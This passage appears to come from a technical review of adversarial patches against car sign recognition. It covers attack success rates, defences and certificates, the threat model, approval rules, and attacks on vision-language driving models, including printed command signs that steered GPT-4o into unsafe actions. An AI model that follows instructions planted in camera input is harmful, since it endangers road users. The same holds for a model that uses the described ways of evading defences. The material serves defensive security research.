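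The 71.2% figure also overstates the patch's effect. It is RP2's result on YOLOv2, which detected no stop signs beyond 20 m, with or without the patch. Across the same distance bands, YOLOv2 missed the clean sign 66.4% of the time on average, so the patch added only 4.8 percentage points. The 2025 scores have the same problem. Their full-access results for RP2 match these measurements in every band, and within 30 m YOLOv2 missed the clean sign 49.6% of the time and the patched sign 56.8% of the time.

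Wang, Luo and colleagues then changed the search in a design they call SysAdv. Earlier attacks weighted all sign sizes equally, but a car moving at constant speed spends much more time far from a sign than close to it. Since the sign's width in pixels, s, is inversely proportional to distance, the number of frames near a given width is proportional to 1/s². A sign therefore appears about 20 pixels wide four times as often as 40 pixels wide, and SysAdv weights the sizes accordingly. It also limits the search to distances that matter for stopping, from the farthest point at which the detector finds a clean sign to the point where braking has to begin.

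The next table shows how often the simulated car crossed the stop line. Each figure covers ten runs. The table leaves out speeds at which the car failed to stop for the clean sign.

| Attack and model | Speed | Original | Sizes only | Range only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
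| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

With both changes, the average rate rose from zero to about 72%. The 10% result also needed a smoothness term in the search. Most of the gain came from attacking at the right distances. For FTE on YOLOv5, average success rose from 41.0% to 62.3% over all distances, but from 26.6% to 57.4% within the range that mattered for stopping.

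The original attacks' zero violation rate also depends on the simulated car. When Wang, Luo and colleagues varied the tracker's settings and the braking force at 35 mph, the original FTE patch caused violations in 18% of runs on average, and in 50% with one combination of settings. An earlier adversarial T-shirt, also without SysAdv, led to collisions with a simulated pedestrian in about 47% of runs. Frame averages are therefore a poor guide to what happens on the road, but a published attack can still have serious effects if it works well within the car's braking range.

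The scores for spatial memorization can also be misleading about braking. The improved FTE patch never hid the sign from YOLOv5 between 5 and 10 m, so its hiding score over the full approach is zero. At 35 mph, the simulated car still crossed the line in all ten runs, because it needed about 20 m to stop and detected the sign too late. The score works better for speed limits, because a car that recognizes the sign in the last few metres can still display the right limit.

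The simulated tracker deleted a sign after the detector had missed it for a set number of frames, but three of the four production cars kept signs in memory for at least a minute. A car with such a memory might stop for a sign it had briefly detected from far away. That depends on how much detection it needs before it stores the sign, which no one outside the manufacturer has measured precisely.

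Timing also limits appearing attacks. SIB's false stop sign failed in a driving simulation by Ma and colleagues, who attribute the failure to its short range. YOLOv3 recognized their own image from 30 m, but the printed SIB sign only from about 15 m. A false sign recognized that late may still appear on the dashboard, and spatial memorization would keep it there until the car has passed, but the car may have too little time to brake.

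## Defences against patches from unknown generators

A carmaker has to choose defences without knowing which patches its cars will encounter. An attacker might make patches with a GAN, a diffusion model or a direct pixel search, using any surrogate model. A defence trained to recognize one kind of patch may therefore fail against another.

### Training on attacked signs

Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training set with their correct labels. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) applies this to patches. During training, the program places a small rectangle on an image and uses the network's gradients to fill it with a pattern meant to cause a misclassification. It then adjusts the network to give the correct label despite the patch.

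The table gives the percentage accuracy on traffic signs as a patch covers more of the image. The second row shows the older form of adversarial training, which uses images with small changes to every pixel.

| Training | No patch | 5% covered | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4 | 75.9 | 58.6 | 22.5 |
| Small changes everywhere | 96.8 | 86.9 | 70.2 | 40.8 |
| Optimized rectangles | 94.7 | 90.7 | 88.4 | 58.7 |

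Training on rectangular patches lowers accuracy on clean signs by 3.7 points but raises it by almost 30 points when a patch covers a tenth of the image. It needs no samples from an attacker, because the training program makes its own patches. The content of these patches is unrestricted, so in principle they could include any pattern a GAN can generate. But a short gradient search finds only some of the harmful patterns, and these results do not show how well the training works against GAN patches.

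### Finding and removing the patch

Many defences try to locate the patch and black it out or paint over it before the detector runs. SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard are networks that learn from example patches. LGS smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ strongly. NutNet and DIFFender use generative models to find regions that do not look like part of a clean image, and PAD looks for regions whose content does not fit their surroundings.

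*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compares these and other defences on pedestrians, using 13 attacks and 11 detectors. Without a defence, average precision for people was 30.7%. NutNet raised it to 76.5%, PAD to 76.1% and NAPGuard to 75.9%. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image and NutNet about 71 milliseconds, while a camera running at 30 frames per second produces a frame every 33 milliseconds.

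The same benchmark includes Hu and colleagues' GAN patch and the diffusion patch from "Diffusion to Confusion". In the next table, "gain" is the number of points by which the defence raises AP. "Overlap" is the area that both the defence and the real patch cover, as a percentage of the area that at least one of them covers.

| Defence | Conspicuous patch: gain | Overlap | GAN patch: gain | Overlap | Diffusion patch: gain | Overlap |
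|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 18.5 | 20.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Adyolo | 23.5 | 17.9 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| NAPGuard | 40.5 | 65.2 | 7.8 | 10.6 | 2.8 | 35.0 |
| NutNet | 38.4 | 20.8 | 7.0 | 38.9 | 10.1 | 13.0 |
| PAD | 34.5 | 21.4 | 9.7 | 25.5 | 13.4 | 18.6 |
| DIFFender | 17.7 | 8.3 | -6.0 | 13.8 | 0.9 | 7.7 |

The gains in AP exaggerate the advantage of a natural look against these defences, because the naturalistic patches did less damage to begin with. Undefended AP was 73.5% with the GAN patch and 71.2% with the diffusion patch, but only 33.9% with the conspicuous patch. The overlap figures are better evidence. All three defences that learn from example patches were much worse at locating the GAN patch than the conspicuous one, while the other three were better at locating the GAN patch.

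The benchmark's conspicuous patches resembled one another in their overall image statistics, and the naturalistic patches differed from them. A network trained mainly on conspicuous patches was therefore unlikely to recognize naturalistic ones. Another common explanation is that these defences look for noise-like texture, meaning strong differences between neighbouring pixels, and that naturalistic patches have less of it. The benchmark's measurements do not support this, since both kinds of patch had similar amounts of such fine detail.

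Retraining on a more varied collection of patches raised NAPGuard's AP from 79.0% to 85.4% under the GAN patch and from 71.4% to 85.7% under the diffusion patch, but the new training set included patches from both methods. It excluded two other patch types. For one of them, retraining raised SAC's result from 4.2% to 71.3% but Adyolo's only from 18.3% to 22.4%. Both excluded types came from direct optimization, not a generator, so the test does not show how the retrained networks would handle an unknown generator.

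A patch finder can also mistake the sign itself for a patch. Ma and colleagues tried three of these defences against DiffSign, their diffusion-based appearing attack. The attack succeeded in 83% of cases with NAPGuard, about the same as the 82% without a defence in their digital simulation. SAC reduced success to 58% and NutNet to 44%, but with NutNet the detector found only 4% of real signs. Simple filters such as blurring and JPEG compression stopped some attacks when applied at high strength, but they also worsened ordinary detection.

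Ma and colleagues think a better approach is to make detectors give more weight to text. When they removed the text from the prompt for a stop sign, only 19% of people still recognized a stop sign, while the detector recognized one in 82% of cases. If detectors relied on text as people do, an attacker would have to write "STOP" on the image, which would make it an ordinary fake sign. Results from ContraNet, a defence that checks whether an image's meaning agrees with the model's prediction, partly support the idea. ContraNet caught the DiffSign images without text but missed ones with text, even though people might not be able to read that text.

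Other methods for removing patches from signs also depend on examples. *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (2023) describes a network that finds the patch and fills in the sign behind it, after training on pairs of attacked and clean images. Its GTSRB test used only images of at least 90 × 90 pixels, which excludes most distant signs, and none of its three attacks uses a GAN. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that defence algorithms are generally weak against unfamiliar patches. Earlier defences also struggle with patches that blend into the background, which is partly why Wang, Ni and colleagues designed APEX (2026), a method that needs no training on patches.

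### A GAN that defends the classifier

*GAN-Based Single-Stage Defense for Traffic Sign Classification Under Adversarial Patch Attack* (Enan and Chowdhury, 2025) uses a GAN to defend against patches. "Single-stage" suggests that the system repairs the image in one pass, without first locating the patch. It works in front of any sign classifier. AR-GAN (Salek, Mamun and Chowdhury, 2024), an earlier system from the same university, uses a generator to reconstruct the sign image before classification, but it addresses slight changes to the image rather than patches.

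Enan and Chowdhury report that their defence improves accuracy under attack by up to 80.8%, and by 58% across all the sign classes they studied. The abstract does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative gains. Another version of the abstract, listed on the website Wizwand, gives 90% and 55% instead. This version also says the defence is much faster than multi-stage methods, and the listing gives a time of 0.08 milliseconds.

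The defence needs no prior knowledge of a patch's design, according to both versions, and works on patches of varying sizes, which would make it well suited to unknown generators. However, the abstracts name neither the dataset nor the attacks, and a network that isn't told a patch's design can still depend on the kinds of patch in its training data. The figures are therefore not evidence of protection against PS-GAN, latent search, or an attacker who optimizes a patch through the defending generator.

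### Certificates that cover any pattern

A certified defence proves that no patch up to a given size can change the answer for a particular image. PatchGuard does this with a network whose internal features each depend on only a small part of the image. A patch can then corrupt only a few features, and the defence masks any features with suspiciously strong evidence for a class. Restricting the network in this way makes it less accurate on clean images.

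*PatchCleanser* works with any classifier because it masks the image instead. Suppose a defender has four overlapping masks, placed so that any patch up to the assumed size fits entirely inside at least one of them. The classifier reads a clean 80 km/h sign under each mask and each pair of masks, ten images in all, and answers 80 every time. An attacker then adds a patch that fits inside mask 2. The grid shows the classifier's answers when the defence applies the row's mask and the column's mask together:

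```
          mask 1   mask 2   mask 3   mask 4
mask 1      120       80      120       30
mask 2       80       80       80       80
mask 3      120       80      120      120
mask 4       30       80      120      120
```

Wherever mask 2 appears, it hides the whole patch. The classifier then receives the same image as it did for the clean sign, so row 2 and column 2 must contain only 80s. The attacker may control all the other answers.

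The defence first compares the four single-mask answers on the diagonal: 120, 80, 120 and 120. Because they differ, it checks the minority answer against the others in its row. Every answer in row 2 is 80, so the defence outputs 80.

No other patch inside mask 2 can do better. Mask 2's answer is fixed at 80, so if the four single-mask answers agree, they agree on 80. A wrong minority answer always fails the check because its row has an 80 in column 2. So 80 stands if it is the most common answer, and if it is not, row 2 passes the check and restores it. The same argument works for the other masks.

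This proof depends on the size of the patch and the classifier's predictions on the clean image, not on how the attacker made the pattern. It therefore covers a PS-GAN scrawl, a BigGAN dog and a patch optimized against the defence itself, but not a larger patch or two separate stickers. If the classifier misclassifies the clean sign under even one pair of masks, the defence cannot certify that image.

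Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the defence classifies correctly and for which it has such a proof. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) measured it on GTSRB in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. The ImageNet figures come from *CertMask* by Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), and *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) gives the same figures for PatchCleanser.

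| Defence and classifier | Images | Patch size | Accuracy without a patch | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard, BagNet | ImageNet | 2% | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser, vision transformer | ImageNet | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| CertMask, vision transformer | ImageNet | 2% | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| PatchCleanser, ordinary ResNet-50 | GTSRB | 2.4% | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| PatchCleanser, ResNet-50 trained with masks | GTSRB | 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% |

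Without suitable training, the method works poorly on signs, as the 4.8% shows. A mask over the centre of a speed limit sign can hide the digits, so 30, 50 and 80 look the same. On a smaller network, Saxena and colleagues found that masks at the border caused about 3% errors, while the four central masks caused 50% to 59%. None of the 651 speed limit images received a certificate. The researchers then trained both networks on images covered by random pairs of the same masks, choosing central masks more often.

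The 55-point gain does not show that this training method is necessary. PatchCleanser normally fine-tunes its classifiers on images with random blank squares, and Saxena and colleagues' baseline omits that step. Saxena and colleagues also trained each network only once and used 2,000 of the 12,630 test images.

CertMask's 75.5% is not comparable to PatchCleanser's proven figure, because Lyu and colleagues' four theorems concern how the masks cover a patch and do not rule out a wrong final answer. CertMask uses one round of masks, arranged so that exactly k of them hide any patch. If the predictions disagree, its published rule picks a class that appears exactly k times or, if there is none, the most common class. Suppose there are 36 masks and k is 6. The six masks that hide the patch give the correct class. If the patch leaves one of the other 30 predictions correct and changes the remaining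 29 to the same wrong class, the correct class appears seven times. No class then appears exactly six times, so the rule picks the most common class, which is wrong.

A single round is meant to reduce computation. With 36 masks, PatchCleanser runs the classifier 36 times if all the predictions agree and up to 666 times if they do not. For one sign at 30 frames per second, that is between 1,080 and about 20,000 runs per second. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to images with several labels, reduces the number of masks from 36 to 16, which need at most 136 runs, and loses at most two points of average precision. PatchDEMUX's guarantees weaken for patches that cover 8% of the image or more and nearly vanish at 32%.

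Size also determines which published attacks a certificate covers. PS-GAN's patches on cropped signs are small enough for the 2.4% limit in the GTSRB test. The two printed bars in the small transfer test of RP2 are too large, at about 19% of the sign, and an edge patch that runs around the sign does not fit inside a small square mask. The certificate applies to a classifier that is given a cropped sign, so it offers no protection if a patch stops the detector from finding the sign.

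Certified methods for detectors performed less well in the pedestrian benchmark. Against a strong transfer-oriented patch on YOLOv3, AP was 69.2% with the certified method ObjectSeeker and 87.4% with NutNet. However, these results cover only one attack, and of the two methods only ObjectSeeker has a guarantee against others. A certificate for a clean test image also does not establish whether a sign on the road is safe. *MRCert* (2026) therefore measures how often a defence can both correct and certify an image that already contains a successful patch.

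### Attackers who know the defence

Saxena and colleagues also attacked their networks with real patches, and the ResNet-50 trained with masks reached 85.7% accuracy with the defence. They optimized these patches against the undefended network, so a patch optimized against the network and defence together could lower accuracy further. Only the certified accuracy of 60.0% is guaranteed against such a patch.

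Without a certificate, only a test can show what an informed attacker can do. If R is the step that removes suspicious regions, f is the detector and x' is the patched image, the attacker looks for a patch that minimizes

L_attack(f(R(x'))) + μ L_evade(x')

The first term keeps the patch effective after the defence has processed the image, and the second, weighted by μ, makes the patch harder to find. Against LGS, which detects sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, L_evade can simply be a smoothness term. Hu and colleagues' search for GAN patches already includes one for other reasons.

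In the pedestrian benchmark, informed attacks easily bypassed SAC but had little effect on PAD. DIFFender held up better than NutNet because its random steps make useful gradients harder to obtain. Zmask, which detects unusually strong internal responses, and Jedi, which detects high information content, were also relatively robust because patches that avoid these properties tend to be weaker. The benchmark attributes PAD's resistance to the difficulty of optimizing through a complex segmentation model, so a better optimization method might overcome it.

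*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* shows the same gap on a printed sign. Its defence transfers knowledge from a vision-language model to a smaller sign classifier. On the sign with two RP2 bars, it raised correct classifications from 6 to 12 out of 16. The paper leaves attacks by people with access to the deployed networks for later work.

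### Borders printed around signs

An earlier defence changed the sign instead of the car. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Defensive Patches for Robust Recognition in the Physical World*, printed a patterned border that helps a classifier recognize the correct class. They first optimized the border so that a network recognized the class from the border alone, then refined it on four classifiers together. The process resembles the search for an adversarial patch but has the opposite goal, and it doesn't require knowing the attacker's pattern.

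In the test, each of three signs was photographed from nine positions, at up to 1 m. With an adversarial patch on the sign, the classifier was right in 8 of 27 photographs without the border and 17 of 27 with it. The classifier was weak even on unattacked signs, where it was right in 16 of 27 photographs without the border and 19 of 27 with it.

A border that helps one model can harm another. In a test on small everyday photographs, a border made using VGG-16 lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 94.7% to 84.0% on unattacked images and from 53.5% to 27.1% on images with an adversarial patch. Making the border using all four models removed the problem for those four. A road authority would need a border that works on every manufacturer's model, including models that do not exist yet. An attacker could also print the border for a different sign.

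### Other models, other frames and maps

A car could run two different detectors and compare their answers, a defence that requires no examples of patches. It works best against patches that transfer poorly between detectors. In Ma and colleagues' digital test, SIB's false stop sign nearly always fooled YOLOv3 but fooled YOLOv5 in only 0.5% of scenes, so a car that required both to agree would rarely have reported it. DiffSign could have fooled YOLOv5 and DETR together in at most 42% of scenes. Outdoors in sunshine, however, it fooled each of them in more than 90% of frames, so requiring agreement would have helped little.

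Requiring two detectors to agree makes it easier to hide a real sign, because the attacker needs to fool only one of them. If the car instead reports a sign when either detector finds one, the attacker must fool both to hide a real sign but only one to create a false sign. Designers who use several models must therefore still decide which error is worse. PS-GAN's transfer between GTSRB classifiers also suggests that different architectures trained on the same pictures may provide little diversity.

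Voting across frames is similarly limited, because it helps only when a patch usually fails on a single frame. If a car takes a majority vote over nine frames and a patch fools the classifier on each frame independently with probability 0.3, the patch succeeds in 9.9% of votes. With a probability of 0.7, it succeeds in 90.1%. Real frames resemble one another, so voting has less effect than this. It should help most against patches like PS-GAN's printed ones, which caused different misclassifications at different camera positions. Spatial memorization already accidentally protects some cars from hiding attacks, but it also helps false signs persist.

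A car can use map data to flag a 5 km/h limit on a motorway, however the attacker generated the patch. But the map may be wrong about roadworks and other temporary limits, and European rules give a real numerical sign precedence over it. Evidence on how well maps stop patches is missing, because neither Wang, Xie and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues measured the effect of map data in their tests on production cars.

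## What transferability changes in the threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and what follows if the attack works. For someone attacking a production car, transfer removes only the need for access to the car's sign recognition model. The attacker still cannot tell whether the patch works, and the car's software still determines what happens after a wrong reading.

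### The attacker's goal and knowledge

An attacker who wants one particular car to miss a sign needs a patch that works on that car's model. An attacker who wants to disrupt traffic needs one that works on any model common on that road, and every passing car is another chance. Transfer suits the second attacker much better. In the car park tests of published hiding attacks, 2 of 30 combinations of patch, sign and car worked, or 1 in 15. If a patch had that chance on every car model independently, it would fool a chosen model 6.7% of the time. It would fool at least one of ten models with a probability of

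1 - (14/15)^10 ≈ 50%

Real models are not independent. If several carmakers buy the same camera system, a patch may work on all of their cars or on none. Sharing a system lowers the chance that a patch fools at least one model, but raises the number of cars affected when it works. But cameras from the same supplier can still respond differently. McAfee's strip of tape made two Teslas with the same Mobileye camera misread a sign, but not a car with a newer Mobileye camera.

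Most of the knowledge an attacker needs is public. For their stop sign patches, Wang, Xie and colleagues downloaded surrogate models pretrained on Microsoft COCO, a general photograph collection. For the 25 mph sign, they trained their own surrogates on ARTS, a traffic sign dataset. An attacker in Europe can also look up which speed limit signs a car must recognise, because the European Commission's rules on intelligent speed assistance list them for each member state. This catalogue has some value, since Jalwana and colleagues found that surrogates trained on more classes produced stronger attacks. The manufacturer's training images, the network's weights and the car's rule for accepting a sign remain secret.

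### Access, cost and the chance to test

A patch needs no electronic connection to the car, but the attacker usually has to reach the sign itself to hide it from the recognition system or make the system misread it.

Testing the patch takes much more time and effort than making it. Wang, Xie and colleagues drove borrowed or rented cars past 14 signs on an empty roof, three times per sign, which took more than two hours per car. Testing ten car models this way would take more than 20 hours, and the results would hold only for sunny afternoons.

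Without these tests, the attacker gets almost no feedback. Nobody at the roadside can see the dashboards of passing cars. A driver who speeds past an altered sign may have ignored it, and one who slows down may have read it correctly. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments with AdvGAN, feedback from repeated queries turned a weak attack on hidden classifiers into one that usually worked.

Transfer also does nothing about the physical conditions that weaken a printed patch, or about spatial memorization.

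### More cars that read signs

European rules are increasing the number of cars exposed to a single patch. Intelligent speed assistance became compulsory for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for all new cars in July 2024. The rule does not apply to cars registered earlier, according to the European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*, so the exposed share of traffic grows only as people replace their cars. In the United Kingdom, the requirement applies only in Northern Ireland, but the consumer organisation Which? thinks most manufacturers will probably fit the system in the rest of the country.

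The rules do not require a camera, but the approval test is hard to pass without one. The car's map must not contain the positions of the test signs, so the system has to detect the signs or receive information about them in real time from other vehicles. The European Commission describes a camera combined with satellite positioning and up-to-date maps as the state of the art. Mobileye sells a camera-only version and offers its maps for redundancy. In the United States, Wang, Xie and colleagues looked for evidence of such a combination in the websites and manuals of 13 brands with sign recognition. For 12 brands, they found only cameras mentioned. Manuals may leave out technical details, so this is weak evidence that those cars use no map.

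Approval also includes a road test, usually of 400 km, in which the system must identify the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the distance and at least 80% on each of three types of road. A system can be wrong for up to 40 km of a 400 km test and still pass. This tolerance makes sense for a driver's aid, but because of it, an error caused by a patch may not stand out from ordinary errors.

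The manufacturer has to maintain this level of reliability for at least 14 years after building the car. This duty doesn't require it to replace the network, so a patch that fools one model could remain useful for years.

### From a wrong reading to harm

The driver is the last check on a speed display. Under the European rules, speed assistance is a "best-effort driver assistance system", and the driver remains responsible for obeying the actual limit. Drivers can switch it off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car. If the system warns by sound, a false low limit causes unnecessary warnings of up to five seconds each. A false high limit is harder to notice because the car gives no warning while the driver speeds. In both cases, the harm depends on the driver trusting the car over the sign, which a naturalistic patch leaves readable.

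Manufacturers may choose speed control instead of warnings. The car then has to begin slowing within 1.5 seconds of exceeding the limit it has recognized. It does this by reducing engine power, and cars and vans may also brake, but the deceleration must not exceed 3 m/s². Suppose a car at 120 km/h accepts a false 5 km/h sign. Even at the maximum permitted rate, it would take about 11 seconds and 185 m to slow down:

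```
time      = (33.3 - 1.4) / 3       ≈ 10.6 s
distance  = (33.3² - 1.4²) / (2*3) ≈ 185 m
```

An attentive driver has time to override the system by pressing the accelerator harder, but the drivers behind see a car slowing on a motorway for no visible reason. An earlier override does not prevent the slowdown, because the system resumes control when the limit it recognizes drops.

When cruise control is on, the car may slow down by itself or give a visible and audible warning. Neither function can make the car speed up. A false high limit becomes more dangerous if cruise control adopts it as the new target speed, as it did when McAfee's Tesla began accelerating towards 85 mph.

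Speed assistance has no role at a stop sign, and the driver gets no reminder if the car fails to detect the sign. Emergency braking works whether or not the car has read the sign. From 7 July 2026, new cars and vans in the EU must have emergency braking that detects pedestrians and cyclists, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026).

A driverless car has nobody on board to correct a misread sign, but it may have more evidence to check the reading against. A map can contain a stop sign that the camera misses. Lidar cannot read the sign, but it can detect a vehicle or pedestrian crossing the road. A missed sign would therefore cause a collision only if these other sources also failed or the planning software gave them too little weight. The car is more exposed at roadworks, where a temporary sign may be missing from the map. These conclusions are inferred from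 how the parts work rather than from tests, because all the production cars in the published tests had human drivers. The European speed assistance rules do not settle how exposed a driverless car is, since they allow the function to switch off when an automated driving system controls the speed.

### What a GAN adds to tape or a covered sign

The case against using a GAN is that simpler methods need no surrogate model and are far more certain to work. Covering a stop sign hides it from every camera, whatever network the system uses, and also affects people in cars without sign recognition. An attacker who wants to show a false speed limit can put up an ordinary fake sign.

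The experiments also give an attacker little reason to prefer a GAN. Hu and colleagues' GAN patches were less effective than a conspicuous patch, and those of D'Urso and colleagues outperformed plain squares only at close range. McAfee fooled the sign recognition in production cars with just a piece of tape.

The best argument for using a GAN is that its patches might stay up longer than a cover over the sign. A covered sign is an obvious fault that drivers can report and a road authority will want to repair, while a scrawl that leaves the sign readable is less urgent. If a covered sign affects every passing car and a patch affects only a share s of them, the patch has to stay up 1/s times as long to affect as many cars. With s = 1/15, a patch would need to last 15 days to match a sign covered for one day. That seems possible for something that looks like graffiti, but none of the patch studies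 measured how long a patch would last on a public road.

A patch also affects cars without misleading people. This hinders an attacker if the car has a driver, who can see that the sign shows 30 while the display shows 80, but helps if the car has no driver, because other road users notice nothing wrong. A generator can also produce many different patches, so a manufacturer cannot protect its cars by detecting one pattern. In the pedestrian benchmark, defences trained on conspicuous patches were poor at locating a GAN patch.

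Most of these benefits come from looking natural, which does not require a GAN. Patches made with diffusion models offer the same advantage, as do graffiti-shaped stickers like those of Eykholt and colleagues. Against cars with drivers, covering a sign or adding tape is currently more effective. A GAN patch would become more attractive if driverless cars were common and the patch transferred reliably to their models, but there is little evidence so far of reliable transfer.

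The attacks on production cars described above were all researchers' own tests, so they do not show whether anyone has used an adversarial patch maliciously on a public road. Such a case would be difficult to recognize, because the driver might see only a wrong number on the display and the patch might look like vandalism. A small number of reports would therefore be poor evidence of how often people try.

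### Driving systems built on vision-language models

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in camera images and produces text, such as a description of the scene and a recommended action. A patch can lead such a model to recommend the wrong action without hiding or imitating a sign, and it can even be on a billboard.

In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) used the CARLA driving simulator to test whether patches transfer between three vision-language driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. In one scenario, a pedestrian crosses in front of the car, and a poster on a bus shelter is meant to make the model recommend accelerating or keeping speed. In the other, a motorway billboard is meant to make it recommend turning right, towards a concrete barrier.

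Fernandez and colleagues made the patches without a GAN or access to the models' weights. Each patch started as random noise. In each round, the program picked 20 random directions of change and tested the patch with a small step forwards and backwards along each one. It scored the model's answers by how closely their meaning matched a sentence recommending the unsafe action, then used the scores to adjust the patch towards a closer match. Over 150 rounds, this takes 150 * 20 * 2 = 6,000 queries, the number they report. They also describe averaging over five altered copies of each candidate, which would bring the total to 30,000 if every copy needed its own query.

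The attacker sends these queries to a surrogate and then uses the finished patch on a different model, so the last step is still a transfer attack. The method also widens the choice of surrogates to any model that accepts images and returns answers, including a closed one with a public interface.

Fernandez and colleagues define the transfer rate from source model i to target model j as

T_ij = S_ij / S_ii

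where S_ij is the success rate on model j of a patch made on model i. They define success by frame, as the share of sampled frames in which the model recommends the unsafe action. Each combination had five runs, with about 8 to 12 frames per run. A transfer rate of 1 means that the patch works as well on the target as on its source.

The table gives success rates in per cent for the pedestrian crossing, with transfer rates in brackets.

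| Patch made on | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0 | 58.3 (0.77) | 62.1 (0.82) |
| OmniDrive | 61.7 (0.73) | 84.4 | 68.5 (0.81) |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 (0.91) | 72.1 (published as 0.85) | 71.7 |

The published averages are 0.815 for the crossing and 0.833 for the motorway, but one cell in each scenario does not follow the formula. For the LeapVAD patch on OmniDrive at the crossing, the formula gives 72.1 / 71.7 = 1.01. The published 0.85 matches 72.1 / 84.4, which divides by the success of OmniDrive's own patch instead. The motorway table has the same error, with 0.87 in place of 1.01. Correcting both cells raises the averages to about 0.84 and 0.85.

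The correction matters more for the comparison between models. Fernandez and colleagues describe Dolphins as the most exposed to transferred patches and suggest that OmniDrive's different image encoder partly protects it. With the formula applied consistently, OmniDrive has the highest average incoming rate at the crossing, 0.89 compared with 0.82 for Dolphins. The underlying success rates are nearly equal, with transferred patches succeeding in 63.5% of frames on Dolphins, 65.2% on OmniDrive and 65.3% on LeapVAD. These results give no good reason to think that any of the three designs resists transfer better than the others.

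Comparing patches by transfer rate can also be misleading. OmniDrive's patch has a lower average transfer rate than Dolphins' patch (0.77 versus 0.79), but it succeeded more often on the other two models (65.1% of frames versus 60.2%). Its transfer rate is lower only because the rate is divided by the patch's success on its own source model, which was so high.

The high transferred success rates suggest that using a different vision-language model offers little protection by itself. They are weaker evidence about real cars, because the patches were never printed or captured by a real camera, and the simulated posters were not traffic signs. Fernandez and colleagues compared runs with a patch to runs without one, not to runs with an ordinary advertisement in the same place, so some of the effect may come from adding any striking poster to the scene.

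Vision-language models can also be attacked with written instructions, because they can read and follow them. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed signs with readable commands in the camera's view and searched for the most effective wording and colours. Their attacker can query the target model and knows its operator's instructions, so this is not a transfer attack. When the driving system DriveLM used GPT-4o, it gave the attacker's chosen command for 81.8% of images. When a small robot vehicle faced an obstacle, printed signs made GPT-4o choose to proceed in 87.8% of cases with the sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with it to the side, compared with 4.3% without a sign. The wording mattered more than the appearance. Anyone who knows the language can understand such a sign, unlike an adversarial patch, although Chinese and Spanish commands also worked.

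### What approval rules ask of carmakers

The speed assistance rules concern performance on undamaged signs. Deliberate attacks fit better under cybersecurity rules, in particular *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It requires carmakers to have a certified cybersecurity management system, which authorities reassess at least every three years, and to get separate approval for each vehicle type.

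For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment", manage risks from suppliers and test its security measures before approval. The approval authority must refuse approval if any of this is missing. It must review documents and test a vehicle, either alone or with the manufacturer. In *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval body, describes the approach as audit-based, with interviews and an assessment of the company's management system.

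This framework doesn't clearly cover altered signs. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a manufacturer could argue that a sticker on a sign touches no component. The stronger argument is that the patch attacks one of the vehicle's functions through its camera. Manufacturers also have to consider "other relevant threats" beyond those the regulation lists. Researchers have published working attacks on production cars, and Wang, Xie and colleagues reported their results to all the manufacturers whose cars they tested, so manufacturers would struggle to call the threat unknown.

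A manufacturer's risk rating may determine whether authorities check its protection against altered signs. Authorities test a sample of the security measures and concentrate on the risks that the manufacturer's assessment rates as high. Given the low success rate of attacks on production cars, a manufacturer could reasonably rate altered signs as a low risk to a speed display, and authorities might then leave them out of the tests. That rating would be much harder to defend for a car that steers and brakes without a driver.

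Two other documents cover the subject but add no conditions for approval. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) is a voluntary specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles. The 2025 adversarial machine learning taxonomy from NIST, the American standards institute, classifies attacks and defences and gives them shared names. A carmaker and its supplier can use it to agree on what a "black-box" test means, but it sets no pass mark.

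UNECE also requires manufacturers to keep monitoring vehicles after registration, detect attacks from vehicle data and logs, and deal with serious threats "within a reasonable timeframe". A patch that fools a car involves no electronic intrusion to detect, but other cars' data could provide evidence of the attack. Since a patch rarely works on every model, readings of the same sign will often differ between cars. A manufacturer or supplier that compares these readings could send someone to inspect the sign.
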